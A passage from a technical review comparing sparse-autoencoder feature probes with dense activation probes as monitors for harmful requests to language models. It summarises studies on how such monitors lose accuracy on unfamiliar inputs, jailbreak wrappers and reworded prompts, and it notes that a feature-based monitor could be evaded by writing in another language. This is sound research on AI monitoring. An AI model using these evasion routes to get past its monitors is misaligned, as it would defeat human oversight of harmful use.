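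The part that the SAE threw away (the error) was nearly as useful as the part it kept, but feature-based monitors may not lose much, because both parts can contain the same information. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this overlap comes from shrinkage. The size penalty in older SAEs like theirs pushes every feature value below its true level. If an activation contains 5 units of a "pathogen" direction and the SAE captures only 4.5, the remaining 0.5 ends up in the error. The error would then contain a small amount of every active feature, which a classifier could use just as easily by increasing the weight, provided that there isn't too much noise.

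The researchers described all this work as preliminary and did not test the explanation. Repeating the experiment with SAEs that shrink their features very little could test it. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in Gemma Scope's SAEs or in their own. This is consistent with the shorter reconstructions Engels and colleagues measured, because a reconstruction that omits 19% of the activation's squared length is 10% shorter even if every feature has the right value. If a classifier on the error still did well with these low-shrinkage SAEs, shrinkage couldn't be the main reason. Harmful requests might instead leave traces in so many directions that almost any large part of the activation reveals them.

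A second result from the same experiment is more informative about loss. In cases where the features did worse than the full activation, Bricken and colleagues gave the feature-based classifier the error-only classifier's predicted harm probability as an extra input, and this closed the gap. In those cases, the error contained useful information that the linear classifier had not extracted from the features, though a more flexible classifier might have found it there.

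### Does a monitor need what prediction doesn't?

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which discarding part of the activation improved the model's predictions. Most SAEs read one fixed layer, but ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token. It computes the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to the activation at each candidate layer, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise that probability fastest. It then selects the layer whose activation contributes most to the prediction by this measure and encodes that activation with a TopK SAE.

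When Zeng and colleagues put ScopeSAE's reconstructions back into Llama-3.2-1B, the cross-entropy fell by 0.20, whereas a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. To find out why, they divided ScopeSAE's error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back separately. Restoring the part along the gradient lowered the cross-entropy by a further 0.11, so ScopeSAE had discarded a little information that was useful for prediction. Restoring the perpendicular part raised the cross-entropy by 0.33. The results were similar when they used two or four directions instead of the single gradient direction.

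The SAE's error could still contain information a monitor needs, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 entries, and in a space that large almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to any one direction. The average absolute cosine with the gradient was 0.010 for the error, 0.018 for random vectors, and only 0.033 for the original activation, so well under 1% of the activation's squared length lies along the gradient. Nearly everything the model represents is perpendicular to it, probably including most of what a monitor looks for.

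The gradient also concerns only the next token. A model can store information at one token and use it many tokens later, and this measure counts such information as irrelevant. For example, if a user says in the first sentence that they want to poison someone, this may have no effect on the next word of the request but a large effect on the answer.

Relying on prediction is easier to justify at the end of a request, where the model is about to start its answer. The next token may depend on whether the model will refuse, so a signal of harm could lie partly along the gradient. However, a monitor is most valuable when a jailbreak has worked and the model is about to comply. The model might still represent the request as harmful even though this no longer affects its next token, and an SAE built around prediction would be unlikely to preserve that signal.

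Part of a model's activations can also matter for prediction without helping to classify text. In Delisle and Tan's results, the main direction in Qwen's activations was vital to prediction but almost useless for classification. Zeng and colleagues didn't train a detection probe on either the reconstruction or the error. In their closest test of safety, they adjusted features associated with helpful or harmful responses to change the model's answers. Amplifying the helpful features improved the answer in 62.5% of comparisons, and suppressing them improved it in 35%. Some of the retained features therefore affect helpfulness, but the test doesn't show what the discarded part contains.

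The improvement in prediction was also uneven. ScopeSAE lowered cross-entropy by 0.44 on tokens that the model already predicted correctly and raised it by 0.14 on the others. It made the model more confident in its existing best guess, which improves prediction on average but worsens it when that guess is wrong.

### Why circuit studies keep the error

Researchers who trace how features influence one another across layers face the same problem. They draw a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows show which features affect later ones or the output. A graph of features alone would describe a model that runs on reconstructions, and that model behaves differently from the real one. Some researchers therefore add the error vector as a separate node. O'Neill and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2024) as an example.

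With this extra node, the parts add up exactly to the activation. Let *g* be the gradient of some output with respect to the activation, *d_i* the direction of feature *i* and *z_i* its value. Then

$$g^{\top}x = \sum_i z_i\,(g^{\top}d_i) + g^{\top}b + g^{\top}e,$$

where *b* is the decoder's constant. Each term in the sum estimates how much one feature contributes to the output, and the last term is the contribution of everything that the features miss. If that term is large, the circuit leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, and anyone reading the graph can see that it does.

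Removing the error node at a layer means running the model on the reconstruction there. Zeng and colleagues trained a standard TopK SAE at each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers and tested this one layer at a time. Cross-entropy rose by between 0.07 and 0.39, with the largest increase at the last layer. As O'Neill and colleagues recount, inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

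An earlier study that Engels and colleagues discuss found that these errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work found no such difference when it compared the errors with more realistic changes, which moved one real activation toward another. The damage may therefore come from shifting the activation along directions the model uses, as any realistic change would.

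An error node keeps a circuit accurate, but nobody can interpret its contents. Engels and colleagues tried to explain the error at one layer of Gemma 2 9B using the SAE outputs of the components that feed into it, but could account for at most about 10% of it, so most of the node can't yet be traced to named features. A monitor that reads only features leaves this error out and has no term showing how much is missing. When Bricken and colleagues added the error-based score to their classifier, they in effect gave it an error node. This recovered the lost performance but brought back an input that a reviewer can't interpret.

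## How much accuracy is lost across ordinary classification tasks?

A result from one dataset, such as Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons requests, may depend on whether the dictionary happens to contain the right features for that dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared feature-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets.

### How the comparison worked

Each dataset consists of texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens and a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Only a few of the questions, such as those about toxic language, hate speech and spam, resemble those a safety monitor would answer.

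In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues use the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Each SAE probe is a logistic regression on the *k* features whose averages differ most between the two classes. The researchers set *k* to 16 for probes that people can easily interpret and to 128 for performance.

Five methods that read the full activation serve as baselines for the SAE probes. They are ordinary logistic regression (the dense probe), logistic regression on the main principal components, nearest neighbours (which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The dense probe was most often the best of the five.

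A practitioner can use a different method for each task, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baseline methods improves results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation examples held out from training, then recorded its AUROC on a separate test set. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes included. Choosing the method on the test set could have inflated its score, because a method can do best on one set of examples by luck.

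With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUROC fell slightly because, on those 14 tasks, the SAE probes did a little worse on average than the baselines they replaced. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that one is selected by chance on the validation data, but the SAE probes also scored below logistic regression in a direct comparison.

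The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using a TopK SAE with 128,000 features and an L0 of 55. SAE probes did unusually well on a few tasks but did not significantly improve results overall.

### What more features and a higher L0 gain

Average AUROC across the datasets rose with both *k* and L0. Dictionary width hardly mattered, although narrower dictionaries did very slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues tracked each task separately as *k* grew from 1 to 512. Performance kept improving on almost every task, smoothly on most and with a sudden jump at a particular *k* on some. A probe with 128 features therefore still has some selection loss.

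For small values of *k*, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives averages over 113 tasks from the same benchmark, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. One of its SAEs reached an AUROC of 0.791 with one feature and 0.859 with five. For *k* = 128, Kantamneni and colleagues list results for 46 individual tasks on Gemma-2-9B, which average as follows:

| What the probe reads at the last token | Average AUROC | Gap to the dense probe |
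|---|---|---|
| 128 features, SAE with an L0 of 68 | 0.908 | 0.026 |
| 128 features, SAE with an L0 of 408 | 0.919 | 0.015 |
| Full activation | 0.934 | – |

The gap is wider at *k* = 16, but the researchers show it only in graphs. Raising L0 from 68 to 408 removed about two-fifths of the gap at *k* = 128. Both probes read the same number of features, so this gain came from the SAE. The rest can't be divided exactly into encoding loss and selection loss, because the study includes no probe on the reconstruction or on all features.

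The gap of 0.015 is small partly because many of these tasks are too easy to show a loss. On 21 of the 46, the dense probe has an AUROC of at least 0.99. On the other 25, the average gap is 0.025 with the better SAE and 0.042 with the other. A small gap can also matter at a strict alarm threshold. If a task had the average AUROCs in the table, and its scores followed the normal curves of the earlier two-signal example, the dense probe would catch 42% of positive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The two SAE probes would catch 36% and 33%.

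### One feature or many

With the better SAE, a probe on 128 features came within 0.005 AUROC of the dense probe, or beat it, on 20 of the 46 tasks. Ten tasks lost more than 0.03 each and account for over 60% of the total loss. The largest loss was in paraphrase detection, where AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.823. In hate speech detection, it fell from 0.722 to 0.674.

For some tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also report results for the best single feature out of 128 candidates. These single-feature results come from a third SAE, with an L0 of 114, while the 128-feature results below come from the SAE with an L0 of 408.

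| Task | Best single feature | 128 features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| News story is fake | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Message is spam | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Text is by an AI | 0.816 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Headline dates from Trump's presidency | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
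| Question is about belief states | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.985 |

The SAE has a feature for living rooms, so a monitor for that phrase could read that feature alone and lose almost no accuracy. It seems to have no feature for belief states, and the best candidate, which responds to words about status or condition in technical and medical texts, does little better than guessing. Yet 128 features together nearly match the dense probe, so the SAE kept most of the relevant information, spread over many features. In an earlier post about the same project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels observed that SAE probes tended to compare better with the baselines when a single feature was enough for the task.

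A high score from one feature doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the concept. One feature separated three news topics from other news with AUROCs of about 0.99, although its description mentions mathematical and programming notation. It also scored 1.000 at identifying short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was tracking text length, which happened to differ between the classes.

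### Scarce data, uneven classes and wrong labels

A sparse probe might do better than a dense one when training data is poor, because it has fewer weights to fit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in three ways.

They first cut the training set to sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results at any size. When examples were very scarce, the procedure often chose SAE probes, but only because most methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

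The earlier post was more optimistic, reporting that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. But it also reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. Using them can therefore lower average accuracy even if they win a third of the time, and a designer can't tell beforehand whether they will win or lose.

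The second test varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Again, SAE probes did not help on average, though the procedure chose them more often when the share was near either extreme. For most monitors, far fewer than 5% of requests are harmful, so they face a greater imbalance than this test covered.

In the third test, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels and compared a 128-feature probe directly with logistic regression, because mislabeled validation examples can't reliably show which method is better. The earlier post had reported that SAE probes won on more than 60% of datasets at the highest noise levels. In the larger study, SAE probes still won on many datasets but did no better than logistic regression on average. Subhash and Josh have since noted on the post that their results are now substantially more negative.

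Reading less can protect a probe from bad labels, as the mislabelled grammar dataset shows. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the majority vote. On the sentences where the vote and the original label differed, a classifier using a single feature for ungrammatical text was the most accurate, followed by one using 128 features and then the dense probe. The dense probe had apparently learned some of the labelling errors. But all three had about the same accuracy on the whole test set, so the single-feature classifier must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences.

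### Shifted inputs

Kantamneni and colleagues also built or borrowed eight out-of-distribution test sets of 300 examples each. Three translate the texts into another language, and three use altered names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The last two are extreme versions of the grammar and logical-entailment tasks. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression and never had the general advantage the researchers hoped for. Smith and colleagues got similarly disappointing results with harmful requests.

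The probes might have failed because they relied on accidental patterns in the training data. To check, the researchers took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly and found the eight most useful features for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put features that looked accidental at the bottom. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked features one by one until only the top one remained.

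| Task | Change in OOD AUROC from eight features to one |
|---|---|
| Text contains "living room", translated into French | +0.024 |
| Logical entailment, extreme version | +0.052 |
| Historical figure is a politician, altered names | −0.077 |

(In the main text of the paper, the last change appears as an increase. That must be a slip, because the same passage concludes that the task needs all eight features, and the appendix lists it as the one task on which pruning failed.)

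The two gains are small compared with the performance lost under the shift. The living-room feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, so removing the probe's other seven features could not restore its performance. The feature was relevant, but it represented the English phrase rather than the concept. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French.

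The feature that o1 ranked last, for laboratory materials and equipment, had the highest OOD score of the eight, at 0.648. A reviewer who pruned features by their descriptions would have removed it first. The researchers didn't find out why it scored highest.

Subhash and Josh found the same failure with a feature for "control group", which worked perfectly in English but was not active on the Spanish, German or French translations. They blame the Gemma SAEs' training data, which was mostly English. In their early results, translation was the only shift on which SAE probes clearly lost, and the other differences were within the margin of error. Part of the OOD loss may therefore come from gaps that a more varied SAE training set could fill. Someone could evade a monitor that reads only English features by writing in French, even if the model understands both languages equally well.

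### Reading more than the last token

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried max-pooling the features over the whole text, and at first SAE probes seemed to benefit greatly. Their win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. (These percentages correspond to one and nine of the 46 listed tasks, although the paper gives the sample as 60.)

The baselines were still reading a single token, however. The researchers therefore built a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

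$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v^{\top}x_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{q^{\top}x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^{\top}x_s}}$$

The weights *v* score each token, and the weights *q* determine how much each token's score counts. Once both sides could choose between last-token and pooled probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, or four tasks in 46. The averages over those tasks, using the SAE with an L0 of 408, are:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
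|---|---|
| Dense, last token | 0.934 |
| Dense, learned attention | 0.940 |
| 128 features, last token | 0.919 |
| 128 features, highest value over all tokens | 0.924 |
| 128 features, average over all tokens | 0.876 |

Max-pooling barely changed the average for SAE probes because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On hate speech, where one word anywhere in the text can determine the label, it raised AUROC from 0.674 to 0.788, well above the last-token dense probe's 0.722 but below the attention probe's 0.812. On the task of identifying whether a person is a singer, it lowered AUROC from 0.946 to 0.862. On tasks like these, which tokens a probe uses matters more than whether it uses features or the full activation.

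Pooling may also explain why Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for features. Their dense baseline used the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this baseline weak because individual entries mean little.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE features beat dense probes, in their case on safety-related datasets, but their dense probes read only one token. They converted each feature to a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they tried this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the two studies also selected features and trained classifiers differently.

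### What the design leaves open

Every task in the study comes with labelled examples of exactly the concept to be detected, which is the best case for a dense probe. The study also reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show how many cases each probe would catch at a low false-positive rate.

The choice of layer may favour the baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that the model might represent a concept with a few clean features at another layer. A dense probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak clues, which a probe with few features can't do. One of the researchers replied that this does favour dense probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

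Almost all the results come from one type of SAE in one collection. The exceptions are the Llama replication and the comparison of older and newer designs. That comparison covered eight designs on Gemma-2-2B and found no statistically significant trend. All these SAEs select their features in a single quick pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines whether a slower search would select better ones.

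Another commenter doubted that even an ideal SAE, with a perfect feature for everything the model represents, would perform best in this comparison, because a dataset's labels may not match any single concept in the model. The reply was that this might be true but would still make SAEs much less useful for practical tasks.

Artificial data can show whether the shortfall comes from the SAEs or from a mismatch between labels and concepts, because the labels can be the true features themselves. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dense probes trained on such labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.) An ideal SAE would have detected these features almost perfectly, so the shortfall here comes from the SAEs.

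### What the researchers still consider useful

Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as one rigorous data point, not a verdict on SAEs in general. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that SAEs currently have their strongest case in tasks that require interpretation, such as the dataset checks described earlier. They suspect that their dense method for such checks would miss an accidental pattern if it were only the second or third strongest signal in the data. They suggest that SAEs might show an advantage on a benchmark that gave researchers a short time to find such problems.

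They consider their results largely irrelevant to people who want SAEs only to discover features without labels. For classification, they would like SAEs to be trained directly for interpretability or for performance on practical tasks, even if this makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

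## How much was lost in detecting harmful requests?

Unlike Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstruction, so they could measure encoding loss by itself. They tested how well probes detect users asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, a task that real monitors face. They chose it partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there. They published the results in March 2025 as informal research notes.

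### The test

The model is the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the probes read layer 20, where results were most reliable. A prompt counts as harmful if the user wants something harmful, even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply. The training set combines harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

Smith and colleagues made the task harder by putting some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios. They also added instructions that make a harmful-looking text innocent, for example by asking only how many words it contains. A probe that reacts only to dangerous vocabulary would raise false alarms on these innocent requests.

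The out-of-distribution (OOD) set draws on different sources from the training set: another collection of harmful requests (AdvBench), toxic-sounding prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. It also disguises requests differently. Four jailbreaks appear in training and two others in the OOD test, and the researchers tended to keep the stronger ones for the test. They also split the innocent instructions, with two in training and two in the OOD test. There are 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

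The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, whose developers trained them on general text. Such text may contain little of what matters in a conversation, so Smith and colleagues also fine-tuned the SAEs on the model's chat responses. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

In this study, pooling by taking the highest value over all tokens was only slightly better than reading one fixed token at the end of the user's message. The researchers suspect that the model already gathers information about harm at that token.

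### What each probe lost

The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set, despite the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The table shows the encoding loss, which is how much lower the AUROC was for a linear probe on the reconstruction.

| | Training set | Ordinary test set | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

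The loss is barely noticeable on familiar requests, but with the original SAE it is about 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. The dense probe, with an AUROC of 0.999, ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 49 of every 1,000 for the probe on the reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues don't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores followed the normal curves of the earlier two-signal example, the dense probe would catch 98% of harmful OOD requests at a 1% false-positive rate, and the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction would catch about half. Real scores could give quite different figures, but the example shows that a loss of 0.048 from near-perfect performance can be serious.

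The results for small numbers of features appear only in graphs, so the exact selection loss is unavailable. It was large with one feature, and even the best single feature couldn't fit the training set, where the loss from encoding was less than 0.001. Fine-tuning on chat data improved the best single feature considerably, and in some cases it performed nearly as well as the dense probe on the OOD set.

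Smith and colleagues then tried between 2 and 50 features. In their summary, they say it took about 20 to fit the training set and do well on the ordinary test set. In the body of the text, they say the gap between the sparse and dense probes largely closes from five features upward, although a small one generally remains. Both could be true if the first five features close most of the gap and the next fifteen close the rest. On the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, however, the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

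A second way of choosing features, a regression that considers all of them together and penalizes large weights, gave similar results to ranking them one at a time. The simple ranking method therefore probably didn't cause the loss.

According to the summary, fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes but reduced the OOD encoding loss by only a fifth. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from lower selection loss, meaning that the fine-tuned SAE kept only a little more of the relevant information but concentrated it in fewer features.

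### Why the loss appeared only on unfamiliar requests

A probe can lose a useful signal without making more mistakes if it can still use other signals. Suppose an activation contains three independent signals, and in each, the averages for harmful and harmless training texts are 3 standard deviations apart. Two reflect harm. The third reflects style, such as whether the text is phrased as an order, and matches the labels only because of how the examples were collected. A probe trained on these texts gives all three signals the same weight.

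If the SAE discards one of the two harm signals, the remaining harm signal and the style signal still separate the classes almost perfectly on familiar texts. But on unfamiliar texts, style is unrelated to harm and only adds noise.

| Signals available to the probe | AUROC on familiar texts | AUROC on unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two harm signals and style | 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| One harm signal and style | 0.9987 | 0.933 |

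The SAE discards the same signal in both columns, but AUROC falls by 0.001 in one and 0.06 in the other. These losses are close to those Smith and colleagues measured, though that doesn't prove their probes worked this way.

The SAE may also discard more when the input is unusual. *At the Edge of Understanding* found this effect with misspelled text, where it grew with the share of typos and held for SAEs trained from different random starts. If jailbreaks have the same effect, the features become less accurate on the requests for which the monitor has the fewest other clues. Fine-tuning on chat data should then help mostly on unfamiliar requests. Consistent with this, it lowered the OOD loss but slightly raised the tiny loss on the ordinary test set.

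Designers who check a feature-based monitor only on texts like its training data could therefore conclude that they had lost nothing.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Smith and colleagues propose four reasons why sparse probes failed to find the true signal, and they guess that several apply at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. The researchers would regard that as a fundamental problem for SAEs if it came from the concept itself. The label might instead be fuzzy, because people disagree about what counts as harmful, but then it would be surprising for a dense probe to work so well on other people's datasets. One could test whether the concept is spread across many features by adding features well beyond 50 and seeing whether performance on unfamiliar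 requests climbs steadily up to several hundred. Even if it did, that wouldn't explain all of the loss, because a perfect SAE would have no encoding loss, and here the encoding loss was 0.048.

The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly, with features that blend or split them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested SAEs on artificial data in which concepts appeared together that never had in training, and the SAEs did poorly. A harmful request inside an unfamiliar role-play may be a new combination of this kind. The researchers then replaced the SAE's quick encoder with a slow search for the best features. The search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary of concept directions, but it still fell short when it used the dictionary the SAE had learned. The learned directions were wrong, so a better encoder alone would not have closed the gap.

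A third possibility is that the dictionary may be missing some of the directions that make up harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues ran a test on bioweapons requests in which they added the score of an error-only classifier to that of the feature-based one. Repeating that test on unfamiliar requests could check for missing directions, but Smith and colleagues report no such test. Their fine-tuning results are mixed evidence. Chat data helped, which suggests that the original dictionary had gaps, but adding the harmful prompts themselves didn't help further. A stronger version of the test could use a dictionary trained only on texts about the monitored subject, like the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues.

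Finally, accidental patterns may have features as clean as those for the true signal, so limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the right ones. If so, a person could improve the probe by removing features that look irrelevant, though this gave Kantamneni and colleagues mixed results. Smith and colleagues had already done much the same by cleaning their data, so this explanation can account for less of the loss they found.

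Better training could fix the problem if features are missing or badly learned, but a monitor with a short readable list will always lose something if harmful intent is spread over very many concepts. The encoding loss shows that current SAEs cause at least part of the gap, but these results don't show how much would remain with a perfect SAE.

### How far the result reaches

The dense probe benefited from the SAE features it was compared with. Besides the question marks, the SAE had revealed other accidental patterns, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before training the probes. They acknowledge that without this step the dense probe would presumably have learned these patterns too and done worse on the OOD set.

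*False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), suggests how much worse the results can be. They trained classifiers on the activations of seven models, using unmodified public datasets. Every classifier was more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in training. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests that Smith and colleagues also used, the classifiers detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

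Wang and colleagues traced the failure to wording. They had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts with innocent content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still classified most of these prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

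The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Wang and colleagues read the last layer and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so part of the collapse may come from a badly placed threshold. Their training data also lacked the disguised harmful requests, and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, that Smith and colleagues included. The near-perfect OOD score came from a dense probe with clean and varied training data, so designers can't count on it in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports similar problems. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set, and a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another.

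Features would not necessarily have done better on uncleaned data either, because a probe that read only a few of them would probably have relied on the question-mark feature.

The dense probe's score also left no room for improvement, so a sparse probe could at best have tied with it. On a harder task, where the dense probe makes many mistakes, a probe that reads features might avoid some of them. In Anthropic's bioweapons experiment, for instance, probes that read features did slightly better on unfamiliar inputs than probes that read the full activation.

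The study covers one concept in one model, mostly at one layer. Smith and colleagues were puzzled that so many variations of fine-tuning gave about the same result, and suggest that their setup may have been too noisy to show the differences. The gap between 0.048 and 0.039 may therefore be noise. But the jump from 0.0018 to 0.048 is much larger, and the sparse probes also failed only on unfamiliar requests.

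### The decision to do less work on SAEs

When the team announced these results, it also said it would do less fundamental SAE research. It called the findings disheartening but not enough to justify the change by themselves. Other groups had recently found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at classifying text, removing knowledge from models and steering what models write. The known successes mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring models and datasets but thought the field had invested too much in them.

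Critics of SAEs soon cited the result. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks citing it as a case of SAEs losing to a simple baseline. Hendrycks suggests that some concepts may be spread too widely across a network, or models may not use a neat set of human concepts. Smith and colleagues consider a similar possibility, but their experiment doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

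Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tests the wrong claim. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalize better than a dense probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and a negative result would count against interpretability methods in general. Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe reads.

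This objection is strong against conclusions drawn from selection loss, because even with a perfect dictionary, a short list of features might not be enough. It doesn't apply to encoding loss, because the real SAE lost information that the dense probe was using and a perfect SAE would have preserved.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that the team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe. To him, a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

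A reader of the post also suggested that the model might have its own concept that overlaps almost entirely with the datasets' definition of harmful intent but differs at the edges. An SAE that captured the model's concept faithfully would then score worse on those datasets. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would be a fairer test of whether features describe the model, but a monitor has to find requests that people consider harmful, so the mismatch is still a loss for its designer.

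Peng and colleagues, who value SAEs mainly for discovering concepts, think the negative result was to be expected because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't explain the pattern in the data, because the reconstruction also contained less information on familiar requests, where it made almost no difference.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Sparse but Wrong*, calls the wider turn against SAEs an overcorrection and says opinion shifted with the DeepMind post. Garriga-Alonso concedes that SAEs reconstruct activations poorly but expects better engineering to help, for example by letting SAEs use earlier tokens when selecting features.

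In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team looked back on its decision. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, because nobody knew how a given amount of error would affect practical use. It had learned far more from tests like the one on harmful requests. The prediction that an interpretable classifier would be more robust "by and large seems to have been false", the team wrote.

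In the same month, the team released a new collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, though fundamental SAE research remained a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that many researchers had begun using SAEs to trace how models carry out complex behaviour. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model now has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model, the change that had helped most in the harmful-request study.

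## When do a few features match or beat the full activation?

Dense probes did better than feature-based probes on unfamiliar harmful requests. They also did better on average in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison across 113 datasets. Two other studies, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, found that features did slightly better on several tasks. Both studies pooled the features over the whole text, so the advantage might come from the pooling rather than from the features.

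### Where features came out ahead

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The classifiers read the middle layer of either a small 18-layer model or Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set.

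In both models, max-pooled features did at least as well as the full activation on the synthetic sets. But on the human-written set, the full activation was slightly ahead in Sonnet, and in the small model, reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but they point out that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

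One such accident was the feature for academic formatting, which made the classifier more likely to label a prompt harmless. When the researchers removed this feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but stayed about the same on the human-written one. Some of the classifier's success on synthetic prompts therefore came from formatting, which has nothing to do with weapons. A deployed monitor reads prompts that people write, so results on the human-written set are a better indication of how it would perform.

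Features had their largest advantage on a synthetic set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 there, compared with 0.90 for the full-activation classifier. If the scores followed the normal curves of the earlier two-signal example, the feature-based classifier would catch 56% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and the full-activation classifier would catch 30%. When a question about the long-term complications of pneumonia was written in text-message shorthand, the full-activation classifier changed its label, while the feature-based one still labelled the question harmless. These tests change how a prompt is written but not its subject, so they don't show how either classifier would handle a new kind of weapon.

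At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing built monitors for GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, judging whether the model had correctly answered an obscure factual question, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Experts labelled the harassment and violence passages by hand. The SAE was not trained on data chosen for these tasks.

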